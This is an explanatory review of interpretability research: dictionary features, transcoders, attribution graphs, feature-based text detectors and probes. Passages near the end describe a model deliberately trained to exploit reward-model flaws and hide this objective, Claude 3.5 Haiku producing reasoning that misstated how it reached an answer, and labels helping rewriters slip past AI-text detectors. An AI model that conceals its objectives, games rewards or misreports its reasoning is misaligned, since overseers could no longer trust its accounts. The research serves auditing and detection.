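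The circuit they examined most closely handles sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete", not "managers". Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and make matching verbs more likely. Others detect where the clause about the managers begins and ends, and help carry the subject's number past it. The researchers used a high threshold to keep the circuit small enough to label by hand, and the resulting 86 nodes accounted for only 21% of the model's performance.

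### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

Marks and colleagues then used a circuit to repair a classifier. They had trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was male and every nurse was female. The classifier could therefore label every training example correctly by detecting gender alone.

They found a circuit of 67 features behind the classifier's answers. They read the passages that activated each feature and the tokens it affected, and judged 55 features irrelevant to the person's profession, including some that promote words associated with women. They switched these 55 off and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% means the classifier no longer relies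 on gender. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| With 55 neurons switched off | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| With 55 features switched off | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| With 55 features switched off, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

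The comparison gave the neurons an advantage over the features. Almost none of the neurons were interpretable, so the researchers could not select them by what they represented and instead used the balanced data to find the 55 that contributed most to detecting gender. The features still did better without that data. Retraining on only the original biased examples brought the classifier close to one trained on balanced data.

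This is some of the clearest evidence that readable features can be useful, because a person's judgement of what the features meant improved the result. However, the test used one small model and one well-known bias, and the researchers knew what the bias was.

Marks and colleagues also built circuits without choosing a task. They grouped passages automatically by how the model processed them and found circuits for thousands of groups, but did not evaluate these circuits systematically. In one group, the model predicted the next number in a sequence, such as "4" after "A3" and another "A". The circuit contained general features for counting upwards and narrower ones that copied from the earlier pattern, so two mechanisms contributed to what looked like one behaviour.

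### Imitating a layer instead of rebuilding its state

With sparse autoencoders, a researcher can estimate how a feature just before an MLP layer affects one just after it for a given text, but can't describe the steps in between with labelled features. Those steps involve thousands of neurons, each with a nonlinear response that also depends on the rest of the activation vector.

A transcoder fills this gap by imitating the layer. It receives the same vector x as the MLP layer and predicts the layer's output y from a few active features:

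y ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

A sparse autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input, while a transcoder is trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. The transcoder's features can therefore replace the layer's neurons.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. This shortens explanations. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven features for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer transcoder needed only features in the first layer. However, the cross-layer transcoder also hid a loop in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other. If the original model contains this loop, the shorter explanation is wrong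 about how the model works.

The team tested how well the features could replace the MLP layers by substituting them for every MLP layer in an 18-layer model at once. With 10 million features, the altered model's top prediction matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The test excluded the easiest predictions by using only prompts that the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

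Since 50% is too low for a reliable explanation, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement for each prompt they study. They add error nodes for everything the transcoder fails to reproduce, and copy the attention patterns (which tokens the model takes information from) and the rescaling factors from the original run. These corrections guarantee exactly the same output as the original model, so the match isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

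With attention and rescaling fixed, each feature's input is a simple sum:

input to feature t = sum over earlier nodes s of (activity of s × weight from s to t)

Each term is a link in an attribution graph, which shows how the features active on one prompt lead to one output. Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" has a threshold of 2. A "Texas" feature contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2, a feature for naming capitals contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and an error node contributes −0.2. The total is 3, so the feature is active. The total would be 1 without the "Texas" contribution and 1.8 without the capitals contribution, so the feature would be inactive in either case.

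Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so software removes the nodes and links that contribute least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using 30 million features. The model completes one of their prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It could have memorized the link between the two cities, or it could first identify the state and then its capital.

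The researchers read the text that activated each feature in the graph and grouped features with similar roles. This took judgement, since one feature in the Texas group, for example, responds to Texan law and government, but only its connection to the state matters for this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but found human ones more reliable, and none of the automatic grouping methods they tried was good enough.

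The resulting graph contains a two-step route. The "Dallas" group activates the "Texas" group. The "capital" group activates a group that promotes the names of capitals. This group and the "Texas" group together activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut as well.

Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and groups, then checked this in the original model. They inhibited each group of features by pushing its activity below zero. Inhibiting the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but had little effect on the group for naming capitals, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the group for naming capitals made the model answer with something other than a capital. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California.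 When they inhibited the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap, like a successful interchange intervention, is good evidence that a representation of the state affects the answer. It doesn't show how much the two-step route and the shortcut each contribute to the ordinary answer. The interventions also change whole groups at once, and Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. These tests therefore confirm the outline of the graph but not its individual links.

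Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are cases where it worked. Since May 2025, other researchers have been able to make such graphs for popular open models using free software, described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Researchers from five organizations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia.

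### What the graphs leave out

The most serious gap is that the method copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model retrieved information from that token because it followed "Aunt" the first time. Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. The graph shows the model copying the letter of the correct option but not how it identified that option.

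Error nodes can also hide the explanation. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request written in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace what led to the refusal. The graph also contains only active features, although a feature's inactivity can matter. For example, the model has features for being unable to answer a question, which other features suppress when the question contains a familiar name.

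Feature splitting makes it hard to generalize from one prompt to another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve. A graph for one of these prompts would therefore contain somewhat different features from a graph for another.

They also switched features off and found that the graphs' predictions of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, so the graphs are a good guide to which links to test. However, the same change had similar effects in the corrected replacement and the original model one layer later, but increasingly different effects in the layers after that.

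Arithmetic allowed a stricter test of the labels, because the researchers could try all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, the graph shows one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the total. When the researchers inhibited the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so the last digit changed but the tens digit did not. They also found that several labels based on ordinary text were wrong. For example, they had thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. For most concepts, nobody can test every input, so similar mistakes would be much harder to notice.

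### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Such accounts could help auditors find out why a model misbehaves. In a 2025 exercise led by Samuel Marks, researchers trained a model to exploit flaws that its training data attributed to reward models, and to conceal this when asked. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to make the model reveal itself. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. The comparison shows that access helps, but not how much labelled features contributed. A controlled test would give two groups the same access, but only one would have the features.

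Lindsey and colleagues later traced how the objective affected the model's answers. They found a feature that responded when ordinary documents described the supposed flaws. It also fired on all 100 short questions and statements they tested, whatever the subject, when these were presented as a conversation with an assistant, but on only one without that format. The objective seems to have become part of how the model behaves whenever it acts as an assistant.

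Inhibiting this feature and several related ones changed the behaviour. One supposed flaw was a preference for poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. The probability that the model would begin such a verse fell from about 48% to 12%. In another example, the model answered a question about law schools and then advised the user to call the emergency services. The share of samples containing this advice fell from 42% to 6%.

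By contrast, the features for reward-model flaws contributed only weakly to the model's habit of adding chocolate to recipes. General cooking features promoted "chocolate" directly. The researchers had explicitly trained the model to add chocolate, and it had apparently learned a separate shortcut for doing so. Someone who read only the model's answers could not have distinguished this case from the other two. Lindsey and colleagues already knew the hidden objective, however, so their analysis shows that features can explain such an objective once someone has found it, but not that an auditor with no prior suspicion could use features to find it.

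The same limit applies to a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning was misleading. The model had to calculate the cosine of a large number and multiply it by 5, and the prompt suggested that the final answer was 4. The model wrote as if it had calculated the cosine, but the graph shows that it worked backwards from the hint, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to match. They had chosen the prompt expecting this kind of behaviour.

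### A text detector made of labelled features

Another way to make a system auditable is to build it only from features with reliable labels. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues did this for detectors of AI-written text in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Schools and publishers use these detectors to make decisions about people, who usually can't find out why their work was flagged.

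The team took features from four layers of Gemma-2-2B and had a language model label them. They then tested each label by having the model use it to predict how strongly the feature would respond to 50 documents, and kept only features whose predicted and actual responses had a rank correlation of at least 0.7. A simple linear classifier then added up the evidence from these features, so it can list the labels of the features that contributed most to each decision.

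The table gives F1 scores on text like the training data and on two collections of less familiar text, called COLING and RAID.

| Detector | Familiar text | COLING test | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and punctuation counts | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned as a detector | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Features of the fine-tuned Gemma | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |
| Features of ordinary Gemma, public dictionaries | 89.4 | 80.9 | 89.8 |
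| Features of ordinary Gemma, dictionaries adapted to the task | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |

On familiar text, detectors using readable features were almost as accurate as the fine-tuned detector. On the unfamiliar COLING text, the best feature-based detector was far more accurate than the fine-tuned one. But it uses features of ordinary Gemma, so it replaces the fine-tuned detector rather than explaining it. The detector that uses the fine-tuned model's features also performed poorly on COLING. The comparison also lacks a linear classifier on Gemma's unmodified activation vectors, so the advantage may come from Gemma's general knowledge of text rather than from the features.

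To test the labels, Dugan and colleagues had a language model rewrite documents to remove whatever a given label described. If the labels are accurate, removing an important feature should change the detector's score more than removing a minor one. The rank correlation between a feature's importance and the effect of removing it was between 0.69 and 0.81 on peer reviews of scientific papers, and between 0.36 and 0.62 on general text. When they gave the rewriting model the full list of active features and repeated the process three times, 60% to 100% of AI-written documents passed as human. The labels therefore describe something the detector relies on, but people can also use them to avoid detection.

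The labels revealed suspicious cues in the peer-review data. A feature for the punctuation after bold headings fired on more than 54,000 reviews by GPT-4o and only 11 by people. The word "thorough" was a strong sign of a review by Llama. These cues explain why every trained detector was almost perfect on this data, and they may stop working if a model's formatting changes. Whether to remove them is a matter of judgement, since a consistent formatting habit can be real evidence that a model wrote the text.

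Language models did the rewriting in these tests, so the tests don't show whether a teacher or editor would make better decisions with the labels. The labels also tend to be too broad. In an informal check, about half of the sampled labels matched their features almost perfectly, while the rest also described text on which the feature did not fire.

### Detecting a concept that someone has already named

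For a known concept, the usual alternative to a dictionary is a linear probe. It calculates w · x, where w is a vector of weights. Writing x as the sum of the offset, the active features and the reconstruction error e gives

w · x = w · b + f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + … + w · e

A classifier that uses only the features loses the last term. However, its features respond nonlinearly and it can choose a few of them, which might help when there are few labelled examples. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

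Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers on features with ordinary probes in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Dugan and colleagues summarize the result by saying that the classifiers on features did about as well as the probes but no better. An earlier study of Gemma had reported an advantage for features, but its probes used only the last token's activation vector, and the relevant information may be elsewhere in the text. When Kantamneni's team gave ordinary probes a learned weighted average over all tokens, much of the apparent advantage of features disappeared. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the difference in probes may not explain the whole disagreement, because the studies also differed in other ways.

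In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes on sparse autoencoder features were worse than ordinary probes at detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests, and it made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The company still released Gemma Scope 2 that December.

Together with the steering benchmarks, these results make it hard to recommend a dictionary to someone who has a concept in mind and labelled examples of it. They also weaken the common argument that dictionary features should generalize better because they must be closer to the model's own concepts.

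### Finding a concept that nobody has named

In a separate 2025 paper, Peng and colleagues reply that these comparisons test features on detecting or changing known concepts, when features are most useful for discovering unknown ones. A dictionary gives researchers thousands of labelled candidates to search.

Dugan and colleagues describe how Rajiv Movva's team looked for features that predicted something of interest about a collection of texts. A feature for mentions of surprise or shock predicted how much attention news headlines would get, and one for mentions of food safety predicted low restaurant ratings. These findings are about the texts, so it matters little whether the language model uses the features.

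Searching so many candidates also produces false discoveries. If a researcher tests 16,384 features that have no connection to an outcome, about 820 of them will pass a conventional 5% significance test by chance. A feature found this way is a hypothesis to test on new data. In that test, an ordinary probe or a simple search for the words in the feature's label may work just as well as the feature itself.

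The best example of a discovery about a model comes from Lindsey and colleagues' study of rhyming poems. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break between the two, although the researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only at the end of the second line. Inhibiting these features and activating one for "green" changed the final word, but only when this was done at the line break. The researchers found features of this kind in about half of the poems they studied. In the rest, the model may not have chosen its rhyme in advance, or the dictionary may have lacked a feature for the word. A probe for "rabbit" could have detected the same information, but only if someone had thought to look for it on the line break.
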